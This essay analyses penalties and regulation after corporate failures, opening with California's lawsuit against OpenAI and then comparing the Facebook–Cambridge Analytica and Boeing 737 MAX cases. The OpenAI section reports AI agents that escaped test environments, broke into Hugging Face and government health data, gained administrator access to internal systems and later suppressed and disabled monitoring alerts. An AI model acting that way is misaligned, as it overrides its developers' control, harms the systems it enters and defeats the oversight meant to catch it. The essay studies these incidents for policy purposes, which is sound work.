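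Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That doesn't mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks. NPR reports that the number is higher than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and higher than outside researchers had found. Other incidents Bonta describes include unauthorised access to Australian government health data in June and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

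Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe all the incidents it knew about. He argues that any product or service relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

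OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to NPR. Myrow reports that Pusateri denied stonewalling, said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times, and said it had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. So far, no court has ruled that OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance.

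Pusateri has a point about other companies. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR. If a state sues the developer that admits the most, its rivals may decide to admit less. But if OpenAI really withheld what Bonta asked for, the suit punishes concealment as well as the loss of control, and dropping it would teach developers that refusing to answer works. The state can also subpoena records from companies that don't volunteer them.

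### What the remedies would cost OpenAI

Bonta seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends largely on what a court counts as a violation. The table multiplies $2,500 by several possible counts and compares the results with OpenAI's reported revenue of about $70 billion a year. These totals are illustrative and do not forecast what a judge would do.

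| What counts as one violation | Number | Penalty for one defendant | Time OpenAI needs to take it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of control during testing | 80 | $200,000 | 1.5 minutes |
| An agent that joined the attack | 700 | $1.75 million | 13 minutes |
| An action by an agent in the attack | 17,600 | $44 million | 5.5 hours |
| A misled user, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | 13 days |

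The first three counts come from the complaint, as reported by Headwaters Wire. Penalties against both defendants would double each amount, so OpenAI would pay $88 million, or 11 hours of revenue, if every action were counted. A company that expected a $44 million penalty every year would still not spend $50 million a year on monitoring to prevent it.

The number in the last row is invented, but the method has some basis in California law. Courts there have counted deceptive statements by how often the company made them or how many people they reached. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court left the company owing $302 million over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law or a related law on advertising. Bonta's claim that OpenAI misled its users may therefore be worth much more than his claim about the attack itself.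 A company that made no promises about safety could cause the same attack and avoid the largest fine, so the penalty would not necessarily reflect the danger.

The older Unfair Competition Law has at least one advantage over SB 53, California's new AI law. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but the older law's $2,500 penalties total more than that after 400 violations. The older law also lets Bonta ask for remedies other than a penalty.

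NPR reports that the state wants monetary damages, but they do not appear in the complaint's title. Bonta seeks restitution, which would return money or property that OpenAI obtained through unfair competition, and disgorgement, which would make it give up profits from the misconduct. Disgorgement has no fixed limit per violation. If a court found that inadequate monitoring had earned OpenAI a profit equal to 1% of a year's revenue, the company would owe $700 million, about 16 times the penalty for 17,600 actions.

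Proving such a profit would be difficult. OpenAI earned nothing directly from the attack on Hugging Face, and it had not released one of the two models involved, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta would probably have to argue that weak monitoring let the company finish products sooner, and then put a value on the time saved. OpenAI could answer that it spends so much on computing that it had no profit to give up. Even if the state won completely, OpenAI would lose only what it had gained, and penalties based on gain are a weak deterrent when companies often escape them.

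An injunction could matter more than either payment. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. Such an order would apply to future tests, where the danger is, and its cost to the company would not be capped at $2,500. If complying slowed OpenAI's releases enough to reduce its revenue by 1%, the company would lose more than $44 million in 23 days. The order would not bind other developers, though they might copy the safeguards to avoid being sued.

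The state would still have to enforce the injunction. California law allows a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of such an injunction and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. Even a full year of violations would cost only about $2.2 million. The judge could put more pressure on the company by holding it in contempt of court and imposing stricter terms. The judge would also need to know whether new monitoring worked, and few people outside the leading companies can assess that.

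The nuisance claim could also be expensive, because courts can make defendants pay for abatement, which means removing the nuisance. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order for three companies to pay into a fund for cleaning up lead paint in old houses, though it reduced the amount. The companies eventually settled for $305 million. Abatement is harder to define in OpenAI's case. The company might pay for security checks on systems its agents had entered, but preventing another escape would mostly require changing how it tests.

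Ho also hopes that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence, will produce a fuller account of what happened, including what OpenAI's staff knew before July. Hugging Face and other victims could then sue with a better chance of winning, and engineers elsewhere could learn from the failure. But a settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private. OpenAI might pay well over $44 million to avoid disclosing it, and the state would then have to decide whether the extra money was worth losing the information.

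### Whether anyone had to be told

OpenAI told the public about the break-in, but it isn't clear that any American AI law required it to report the incident to a government. Arnold and Llerena concluded in Lawfare in July 2026 that the state AI laws arguably did not. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and California's SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it hurts someone. This one is not known to have hurt anyone.

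SB 53's separate category for models that deceive their developer might still apply. An investigator could argue that the agents deceived OpenAI by escaping from a test environment. OpenAI could reply that getting past a barrier isn't deception, or that the test was meant to provoke such behaviour. The state would also have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. So SB 53, the one state law written to make developers report such events, may not cover this one, which prompted 15 states to demand records.

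New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, required developers to report incidents in which a model acted on its own without a user's request, if they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final version is closer to California's law. A duty like the original would have produced many more reports, some about harmless oddities, and regulators would have needed the staff to read them. But 80 losses of control in one company's testing look like a pattern worth investigating, even if most did no damage.

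Herbosch argues that the EU's AI Act, by contrast, required OpenAI to report the break-in. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and the Act defines these to include serious harm to property as well as death and injury. OpenAI has possible defences here too. The damage to Hugging Face may not have been serious enough, and the Act generally exempts research and testing of models before they reach the market, which could cover the unreleased model.

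Even if Herbosch is right, a fine is uncertain. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack. European law generally forbids penalties that did not exist at the time of the conduct, so a fine for inadequate safeguards in July looks doubtful. But if OpenAI owed the Commission a report and still hadn't filed it in August, the Commission could argue that the violation continued after its new power began. It could also fine the company for refusing to answer a request for information made since then. No court has settled how the 2 August date applies to an incident like this one.

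### What changed OpenAI's behaviour

The laws in force before July did not make OpenAI careful enough to prevent the attack. SB 53 had applied for six months and the Unfair Competition Law for decades. Yet NPR reports that OpenAI later admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If the company considered penalties, they did not outweigh whatever it saved by skipping that monitoring.

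After July, OpenAI strengthened its controls on agents, moved tests to more isolated environments, published reports, set rules for disclosure and paused training, all without having paid anything. The order of events suggests that the incidents themselves were a large part of the reason. OpenAI disclosed the break-in before the 15 states wrote to it, and it began its widest pause five days after a new escape and before Bonta served his September subpoena. It also had a selfish reason to act, because agents that can take over critical systems inside OpenAI threaten its own business and secrets.

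Fear of the law may still have contributed. By late September OpenAI was facing investigations by several states, questions from the Senate and a possible loss of customers' trust, and it knew that its response would become evidence in any trial. These pressures came at the same time, so nobody outside the company can say how much each mattered. A $2,500 penalty is the least convincing explanation. If the six-day pause cost OpenAI even 8% of its revenue for those days, the company gave up about $92 million, more than both defendants together would owe for every recorded action in the attack.

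It is harder to judge whether the changes worked. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That could mean that the new safeguards were failing, that the company was now looking hard enough to find failures it would previously have missed, or both. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, so safeguards that are adequate for one model may not be for the next.

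Governments have gone further since the summer. Legislators have introduced new bills, and on 18 November Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other AI companies over what she called the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue agents. Thomas notes that such an investigation need not lead to charges. For now, OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards are still its own decisions, including when to stop training and, six days later, when it was safe to resume. If Bonta wins his injunction, a judge will have a say in whether the company may drop the safeguards that are slowing it down.

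## Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, 2018–2019

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, was already under a federal order to protect its users' privacy when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on tens of millions of them. The scandal led to a record fine but no comprehensive federal privacy law, which makes it the technology industry's closest match to the forecast about AI companies. It was far from a catastrophe, since nobody is known to have died and the consultancy's advertising probably did not change many votes. But the case does test whether a fine deters a company that can easily afford it.

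### How the data reached Cambridge Analytica

The FTC first accused Facebook in 2011 of deceiving its users. The company had told them, for example, that outside apps could see only the information they needed, when the apps could see nearly everything. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019) describes the order that settled the case in 2012. Facebook had to stop misrepresenting its privacy practices, get users' express consent before overriding their choices, and run a privacy programme that an outside firm would assess every two years. It paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception.

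At the time, Facebook let apps collect data on the friends of the people who installed them. A researcher exploited this with a personality quiz that a few hundred thousand people took, gathering data on as many as 87 million users. According to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico*, the data went to Cambridge Analytica, a British firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign.

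Facebook told users in its settings that they could restrict their information to friends, but their friends' apps could still collect it. In 2014 Facebook said it would end this access. But as Chopra recounts, it let existing developers, including the one behind the quiz, continue for at least another year, and some favoured developers until 2018. Internal documents showed that developers who spent enough on Facebook advertising could keep collecting excessive data, while those who spent less lost access. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers assessed Facebook's privacy programme during these years, but its assessments did not stop these practices. Illinois will rely on similar outside auditors for frontier AI developers from 2028.

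Facebook learned of the misuse in December 2015 but did not tell the public until a whistleblower came forward in 2018, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Ordered To Pay Record $25 Billion in Cambridge Analytica-Linked Case*. Without the whistleblower, the company might never have paid anything.

### The penalties up to 2025

The UK's data protection regulator fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018, the maximum under the law in force at the time of the misuse. In July 2019, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) obtained $100 million from Facebook, which had warned investors that its users' data might be misused when it already knew that it had been. The same day, the FTC (2019) announced a $5 billion penalty for violating the 2012 order.

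Users received nothing from those three penalties and had to sue for themselves, eventually winning a $725 million settlement (Carrier Management, 2023). The judge, Vince Chhabria, found that Facebook had relied on "delay, misdirection, and frivolous arguments" to make the lawsuit harder for the users. He ordered the company and its law firm to pay $925,078.51 for this, and acknowledged that the sum was "loose change" for them.

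Shareholders also sued Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, and other current and former directors and executives, seeking $8 billion for the company. They alleged, among other things, that Facebook had overpaid the FTC so that the agency would not name Zuckerberg as a defendant. The defendants settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial, for a reported $190 million.

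| Penalty or settlement | Who received the money | Amount | Time Facebook needed to take it in, at its 2018 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK regulator, 2018 | British government | £500,000 (about $650,000) | 6 minutes |
| SEC, 2019 | US government | $100 million | 16 hours |
| FTC, 2019 | US government | $5 billion | 33 days |
| Users' class action, 2022 | Users and their lawyers | $725 million | 5 days |
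| Shareholders' suit, 2025 | Meta itself, less legal fees | $190 million | Not paid by the company |

The FTC's penalty was much larger than the others. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019) put it at about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its 2018 profit in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips*. As a share of revenue, it was three times the maximum fine that the EU's AI Act sets for developers of general-purpose models.

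Even so, Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked, as MIT Technology Review points out. Facebook had told investors in April 2019 to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the rise suggests only that the settlement was no worse than they had feared. It doesn't prove that the fine was too small, although critics said it did. Investors' first reaction to the scandal is more informative. On 19 March 2018, the first trading day after the revelations, the shares fell by nearly 7%, which took more than $30 billion off the company's value. They recovered within about two months. Investors may have feared limits on Facebook's advertising business, which would have cost it far more than any fine, and then decided that the limits weren't coming.

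### The dispute inside the FTC

The FTC approved the settlement by three votes to two, with the Republican commissioners in favour and the Democrats against, according to Common Dreams (2019). Both sides agreed that Facebook had broken the 2012 order, but they disagreed about whether the settlement would stop it from doing so again.

Simons and colleagues compared the $5 billion settlement with what they could have won in court. The largest civil penalty a court had awarded in an FTC consumer protection case was $168 million, against the satellite television company Dish Network. That was about 0.02% of the theoretical maximum in that case, which was more than $727 billion. The commissioners thought it highly unlikely that a judge would have ordered Facebook to pay anything close to the settlement amount.

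The FTC majority was prouder of the changes to how Facebook was run. The order created a privacy committee of independent directors, whom Zuckerberg could not remove with his votes alone. He and the company's compliance officers had to certify every quarter that the privacy programme complied with the order, and a false certification could expose them to civil and criminal penalties. Facebook also had 30 days to report any incident that compromised the data of 500 or more users. The majority argued that a court was unlikely to order a new board structure, because the FTC could not show that the old one was illegal.

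Chopra thought the order mostly required paperwork. Facebook had to assess the privacy risks of a new product and write down how it would reduce them, but the company still decided how much risk was acceptable. Chopra compared this to ordering carmakers to document the pros and cons of seatbelts instead of installing them. The frameworks that AI developers write under SB 53 have the same weakness. Chopra also doubted that the privacy committee would matter, because it could not veto anything.

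Chopra's main complaint about the $5 billion penalty was that nobody had shown how it compared with what Facebook had gained by breaking the order. In 2012 the FTC had fined Google $22.5 million for conduct that the agency estimated had gained Google no more than $4 million. By the same ratio, a $5 billion penalty would correspond to a gain of about $900 million, or 1.6% of Facebook's 2018 revenue. Chopra believed the true gain was well above $5 billion, because users who understood their settings might have shared much less, which would have made Facebook less attractive to app developers. This is plausible, but he gave no estimate.

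The dissenters also objected that the settlement protected individuals. It released Facebook's officers and directors from claims over violations of the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including violations the FTC did not know about. Chopra noted that the majority cited no sworn testimony from Zuckerberg to justify this, although the order had bound officers and directors as well as the company. The FTC did bring charges against the former chief executive of Cambridge Analytica, a much smaller firm. Rebecca Slaughter, the other dissenter, wanted to sue Facebook and Zuckerberg instead of settling. The majority replied that releases are a normal concession in settlement negotiations, and that suing Zuckerberg would have vented frustration without protecting anyone.

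The two sides judged the settlement by different standards, and both could be right. A settlement can be the best a regulator can get under a weak law and still leave the offence profitable. The majority partly conceded this when they wrote that limits on data collection were a matter for Congress, because the FTC's 100-year-old statute did not let them impose such limits freely. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) also partly conceded it when it approved the settlement in April 2020, calling Facebook's alleged conduct "stunning" and questioning whether the law was adequate.

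The $5 billion fine is easier to defend when compared with the harm than with Facebook's gain. It comes to about $57 for each of the 87 million users in Cambridge Analytica's files, and many of them may have lost less than that. But Facebook misled many more people than those users, and nobody has convincingly estimated the cost of the lost privacy or of any damage to the election.

### The attempt to tighten the order

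In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to run the effective privacy programme that both orders required. The agency proposed banning Meta from profiting from the data of users under 18, according to TRT World's *Meta seeks to block US regulator’s proposed privacy settlement alterations*. The proposal would also have barred Meta from launching new products until an outside assessor confirmed in writing that the programme complied fully. These restrictions were much closer to the kind Chopra had wanted in 2019.

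Meta disputed the allegations and sued, arguing that the FTC's structure was unconstitutional. A judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction to intervene, but an appeals court revived the challenge in May 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision*, 2025). At a hearing on 12 November 2026, three and a half years after the FTC proposed the restrictions, the two sides were still arguing over who had the power to change the order to include them (Mathur-Ashton, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, 2026).

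The FTC majority predicted in 2019 that the new checks would probably catch any violation and lead to a quick remedy. If the FTC's accusation is correct, the checks may have helped to catch the problem, but the remedy has not been quick. The majority also said that another violation would justify a penalty greater than $5 billion, yet in 2023 the FTC sought new restrictions but no money. Chopra's prediction that the company would offend again looks more accurate, although no court has found that Meta broke the 2019 order.

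The injunction California wants against OpenAI could have similar problems. The FTC's first order against Facebook failed to prevent the same kind of deception that had led to it, and litigation has stalled the attempt to strengthen the second. A judge who orders OpenAI to monitor its agents would need to define adequate monitoring and be able to revise the order faster than the FTC has managed.

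### New Mexico's $25 billion

In December 2019 Chopra told state attorneys general that "the ball really is in your court" (Brody and Larson, 2019, *FTC Democrat Tells States*). The FTC's release did not bind the states. New Mexico sued in 2021, and in September 2026 a jury found that the company had violated the state's consumer protection law nearly 43.9 million times. The maximum penalty, at $5,000 per violation, was $219.5 billion. On 21 October Judge Francis Mathew reduced it to $25 billion, five times what the FTC had obtained for the whole country.

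Mathew relied heavily on Zuckerberg's messages. IBTimes UK reports that in one of them, Zuckerberg suggested giving users a chance to change their privacy settings "but obviously don't encourage it". The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that only a penalty large enough to affect the share price would deter a company of Meta's size. Meta says that it will appeal and that the ruling makes it nearly impossible to do business in New Mexico.

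If the judgment survives, it will be hard to say that Facebook escaped with a modest fine. The judgment also weakens the majority's claim that litigation would have won less, but doesn't refute it, because New Mexico used a different law and accused Meta of lying about hate speech and misinformation as well as privacy. The majority was at least right that litigation would take years. The order came more than eight years after the scandal broke, and Meta has not yet paid.

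Six other states settled their Cambridge Analytica claims for a total of $459.2 million in August 2026, as part of a larger agreement about harm to teenagers. New Mexico's penalty is 54 times that total. Facebook estimated that the scandal affected about 348,000 people in New Mexico, so the penalty comes to roughly $72,000 per person, compared with $57 per person for the FTC's penalty. At New Mexico's rate, the penalty for all 87 million affected users would exceed $6 trillion, far more than Meta could pay.

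When penalties vary this much from one government to another, they are a poor guide for a company deciding how careful to be. A cautious company might spend too much on privacy, while a confident one might assume that most states will settle cheaply. The penalty in California's suit against OpenAI is similarly uncertain. If the number of violations were as high as New Mexico's, at $2,500 each, the maximum would be about $110 billion, more than a year and a half of OpenAI's reported revenue. But the Dish case shows that a court may award only a tiny fraction of such a maximum.

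### The laws that followed

Zuckerberg testified before Congress in April 2018, and members of both parties called for new rules. Congress has still not passed a comprehensive privacy law. The bill that came closest, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, cleared a House committee 53–2 in 2022 but never reached a vote of the full House. Its supporters could not agree on whether it should override stronger state laws or how far individuals should be able to sue. Another attempt stalled in 2024, though Congress passed a narrower law that year barring data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to countries such as China and Russia.

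In June 2018, within months of the scandal, California passed its Consumer Privacy Act, which lets people see the data companies hold on them, have it deleted, and refuse its sale. The campaign for such a law began before the scandal. The property developer Alastair Mactaggart started it in 2017 and collected enough signatures to put his proposal to the voters, and legislators passed their own version so that he would withdraw his. The scandal did help him, since Facebook stopped funding the campaign against his proposal a few weeks after the news broke.

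The EU had already adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and the law took effect in May 2018, two months after the revelations. It allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. For Facebook in 2018, the maximum would have been about $2.2 billion, compared with the £500,000 it paid in the UK.

The scandal was therefore most helpful to laws that people had already drafted. Congress had no bill close to passing in 2018, and years of public anger did not produce one. An AI disaster might also hold the public's attention, as Barnett expects, but legislators would have a better chance of acting quickly if they had already agreed on what the law should say.

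Europe's most direct response came in 2024, when the EU adopted a regulation that requires disclosure of who paid for political advertisements and restricts the use of personal data to target them. Its main rules took effect in October 2025, more than seven years after the scandal. Meta called the rules unworkable and stopped selling political advertising in the EU.

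## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018–2019

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, less than five months apart, killed 346 people. The US government responded with a criminal fine and a new law, as forecast for AI companies, but it also grounded the plane for 20 months. The case can be used to compare these three measures and to examine Boeing's conduct afterwards. In January 2024, two days before the company's agreement with prosecutors was due to expire, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight.

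### What Boeing hid from the regulator

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient plane from Airbus. The MAX's larger engines tended to push its nose up in certain sharp, high-speed turns. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose back down without input from the pilot. Boeing later extended MCAS to almost the plane's whole speed range, including the low speeds around takeoff and landing. MCAS took its readings from one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off.

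The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, has one group that decides whether a plane is safe to fly and another that decides how much training its pilots need. In the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Boeing admitted that it told the safety group about the wider role of MCAS but deceived the training group about it. Boeing wanted the FAA to require only training that a pilot could finish on a tablet in a few hours, because flight simulator sessions would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines to adopt.

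In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX noticed in a simulator that MCAS was active at low speeds. He told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". According to the facts Boeing admitted, neither man corrected the FAA's mistake, and the chief technical pilot twice asked the agency to delete MCAS from its training report. The FAA did so, and airlines' manuals and training materials also left out MCAS.

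The first plane, flown by Lion Air, crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Fortune (2024) reports that the pilots did not know about the software. The second plane, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Its pilots knew about the software but could not control the plane after a faulty sensor triggered it.

The FAA could have grounded the MAX after the first crash. In December 2018 its own analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After the second crash, China was the first country to ground the plane, and the FAA followed on 13 March 2019. If the FAA had grounded it in December, the 157 people on the Ethiopian flight would probably have lived.

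### What the crashes cost the company

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, but immediately suspended the charge under a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion and improve its controls against fraud. If it complied for three years, prosecutors would drop the case.

The criminal fine was less than a tenth of the $2.5 billion. The table compares Boeing's main costs with its 2018 revenue of about $101 billion.

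| Cost | Amount | Time Boeing needed to take it in |
|---|---|---|
| SEC penalty for misleading investors, 2022 | $200 million | 17 hours |
| Criminal fine, 2021 | $243.6 million | 21 hours |
| Fund for the victims' families, 2021 | $500 million | 43 hours |
| Compensation to airlines under the agreement, 2021 | $1.77 billion | 6 days |
| The grounding, as Boeing estimated it in January 2020 | $18.6 billion | 67 days |

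The last two rows overlap because Boeing's estimate for the grounding included $8.3 billion in compensation to customers. The agreement let Boeing subtract whatever it had already paid the airlines, so not all of the $1.77 billion was a new cost. Most of the other $10.3 billion in the estimate came from building planes more slowly and less efficiently. The estimate did not include cancelled orders.

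The table also leaves out most of what Boeing paid families who sued, because those settlements are largely confidential. Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, so juries only have to decide how much it owes. The first jury awarded about $28 million for one victim in November 2025. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* reported in August 2026 that another family was preparing for the third trial over the crash. Damages of $28 million for each of the 346 people killed would total $9.7 billion, about 40 times the fine.

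Prosecutors set the fine equal to the amount they said Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, based on the company's own estimate of what that training would cost. Federal sentencing guidelines would have allowed twice as much. A fine that only takes back the gain is a weak deterrent, and Boeing's real gain was probably larger than the fine, since cheap training also helped it win orders over Airbus.

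The grounding cost enough to change whether the deception made financial sense. If hiding the truth about MCAS saved $243.6 million and a grounding cost $18.6 billion, the deception would lose money on average if it raised the chance of a grounding by more than 1.3 percentage points. The grounding also cost more than the value the government would have placed on preventing the deaths. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing a death at roughly $11 million at the time, or $3.8 billion for the 346 deaths. By that measure, the threat of a grounding would have been a strong enough deterrent even if only one in four such disasters led to one.

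Yet the prospect of a grounding did not deter Boeing, although the FAA had grounded its 787 for about three months in 2013. One explanation is that individual employees had different incentives from the company. In December 2014 the chief technical pilot wrote that if the FAA required more training, he would be blamed for costing Boeing "tens of millions of dollars". Nobody would have rewarded him for avoiding a small chance of an $18.6 billion loss. A penalty also can't make a company guard against a danger it doesn't recognise. Boeing underestimated the danger because it assumed that pilots would recognise a misfire and correct it within seconds.

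The grounding was still useful because, unlike the fine, it kept the MAX from crashing a third time while Boeing repaired it. Before the FAA let the plane return to service in November 2020, Boeing had to limit MCAS's power and make it compare readings from two sensors. The FAA also required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

### The 2020 certification law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. The FAA has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do much of its checking, partly because it lacks the staff to do it all. The Act kept this arrangement but gave the FAA more control over it.

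Under the Act, the FAA individually approves the company employees who check planes on its behalf and assigns them advisers. It can fine a company whose managers interfere with these employees' work. Before leaving a decision about a critical design feature to the manufacturer, the FAA must review the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must also disclose any system that can change a plane's flight path without a command from the pilots, a description that closely fits MCAS.

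Congress therefore did much more than it did after Cambridge Analytica. The crashes exposed specific gaps in an existing approval system, and legislators could close them without first agreeing on whether to have such a system. But the Act mostly dealt with how the FAA approves designs, and Boeing's next serious failure happened in its factory.

The FAA also tightened its supervision of Boeing using powers it already had. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue the certificates that declare each new MAX fit to fly, and it later did the same for the 787. It returned some of this work in September 2025 and restored Boeing's authority in July 2026 after an eight-month review, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026). The restriction on the MAX lasted more than five years after the grounding ended.

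The FAA's fines have been far milder. In September 2025 it proposed a $3.1 million fine for a series of violations, including interference with safety officials' independence, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). In 2018, Boeing took in that much revenue every 16 minutes on average.

### The door panel and the broken agreement

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to allow a repair, and that someone had put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. The investigators could find no record of the removal.

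In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement. Its reasons, attached to its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), describe the same weakness that the panel did, though they do not mention the panel. Boeing had received numerous reports of workers breaking its rules on recording removed parts, and hundreds about improper "stamping", the way workers certify that they have finished a step. At a 787 factory, workers had stamped steps that they had not completed. Boeing had recognized in its own risk assessments that doing work out of sequence could lead it to deliver unsafe planes, but senior executives prioritized keeping planes moving through the factories.

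The agreement failed partly because prosecutors had taken a narrow view of the problem. In 2021 they judged that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it, so they did not require an outside monitor and relied on Boeing's reports about its own progress. In a memo to employees quoted in Fox Business' *DOJ fines Boeing over $2.5B to resolve conspiracy fraud charge*, David Calhoun, then the chief executive, similarly denied that the conduct reflected the company's culture.

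The agreement led Boeing to introduce new rules and training for its dealings with regulators, which directly addressed the deception over MCAS. But Boeing did not extend its controls against fraud far enough into its factories, where false records could also lead the FAA to accept an unsafe plane. An AI company under a similar agreement might likewise fix only the team that caused the disaster.

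### How the prosecution ended

After the breach, prosecutors could prosecute Boeing, and they had its signed admission of the facts. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. The maximum fine was $487.2 million, according to a filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2024), and Boeing had already paid half of that. In December Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal, partly because of provisions that would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of monitor and that addressed diversity in choosing one.

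The Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea after President Trump took office. The non-prosecution agreement of May 2025 required Boeing to pay the other half of the maximum fine and to give the victims' families another $444.5 million. Boeing also had to invest at least $455 million in safety, quality and compliance, but could count money it had spent since July 2024. It would choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor.

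Prosecutors argued that the deal secured immediate benefits and avoided an uncertain trial. They said a jury might acquit Boeing, as another jury had acquitted the technical pilot, and Boeing might dispute that it had breached the first agreement. They also thought Boeing's controls had improved enough that a consultant would suffice.

Some of the families objected on six grounds, which O'Connor set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025):

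- The agreement evaded a judge's review. Prosecutors had promised not to pursue the case even if he refused to dismiss it.
- The government could not enforce the agreement, because the time limit for bringing the charges again had passed.
- Boeing would have no independent monitor.
- The fine was not the largest possible.
- Boeing was using payments to victims to buy its way out of a conviction.
- The supposed risk of losing at trial had no merit.

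US law can allow a fine of twice the offender's gain or twice the victims' loss, and the dispute over Boeing's fine was about which measure to use. The $487.2 million figure was twice what Boeing saved on training. In 2024, lawyers for some families had asked for up to $24.8 billion, based on the victims' losses. The full amount would have cost Boeing more than the grounding did.

O'Connor found several objections persuasive. He called the claimed risk of going to trial "unserious", since Boeing had confessed to every element of the crime. The technical pilot's main defence had been that he was a scapegoat for wider failures at Boeing, an argument that would not help Boeing. O'Connor also pointed out that the government had recently insisted Boeing could not reform without a monitor. He still dismissed the case in November 2025, because the law did not let him overrule prosecutors who had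 acted in good faith.

Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 other families supported the deal and that dozens more did not oppose it, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The new fund provided compensation of about $1.3 million for each person killed, and families could accept the money and still sue. The deal did much less to bring about a public trial or prevent another crash, which mattered more to the families who objected.

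An appeals court rejected the objecting families' challenges on 31 March 2026. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, complains in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court called their challenge to the 2021 agreement premature in 2023 and too late in 2026. The court reasoned that Boeing's breach had ended that agreement, leaving nothing to challenge. In May, it refused to rehear the case, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

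Boeing therefore has no conviction for what O'Connor had said might be "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history". Its two criminal fines together equal 42 hours of its 2018 revenue. A deferred prosecution agreement relies on the threat that prosecutors will revive the charge if the company breaks its promises. Prosecutors began to carry out that threat against Boeing but then settled with the company a second time.

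### What happened to individuals

Boeing blamed two low-level employees for misleading the FAA, according to Fortune. Prosecutors charged one of them, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022. Prosecutors did not charge any senior executive over the crashes.

The board dismissed Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, in December 2019. He left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle the SEC's accusation that, after the crashes, he had misled investors about the plane's safety. He neither admitted nor denied it. His successor, Calhoun, left in August 2024 in a change of leadership that followed the panel blowout. Losing such a job is a real penalty, but Muilenburg's fine was less than 2% of the value of his stock and pension benefits.

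### A supplier with one main rival

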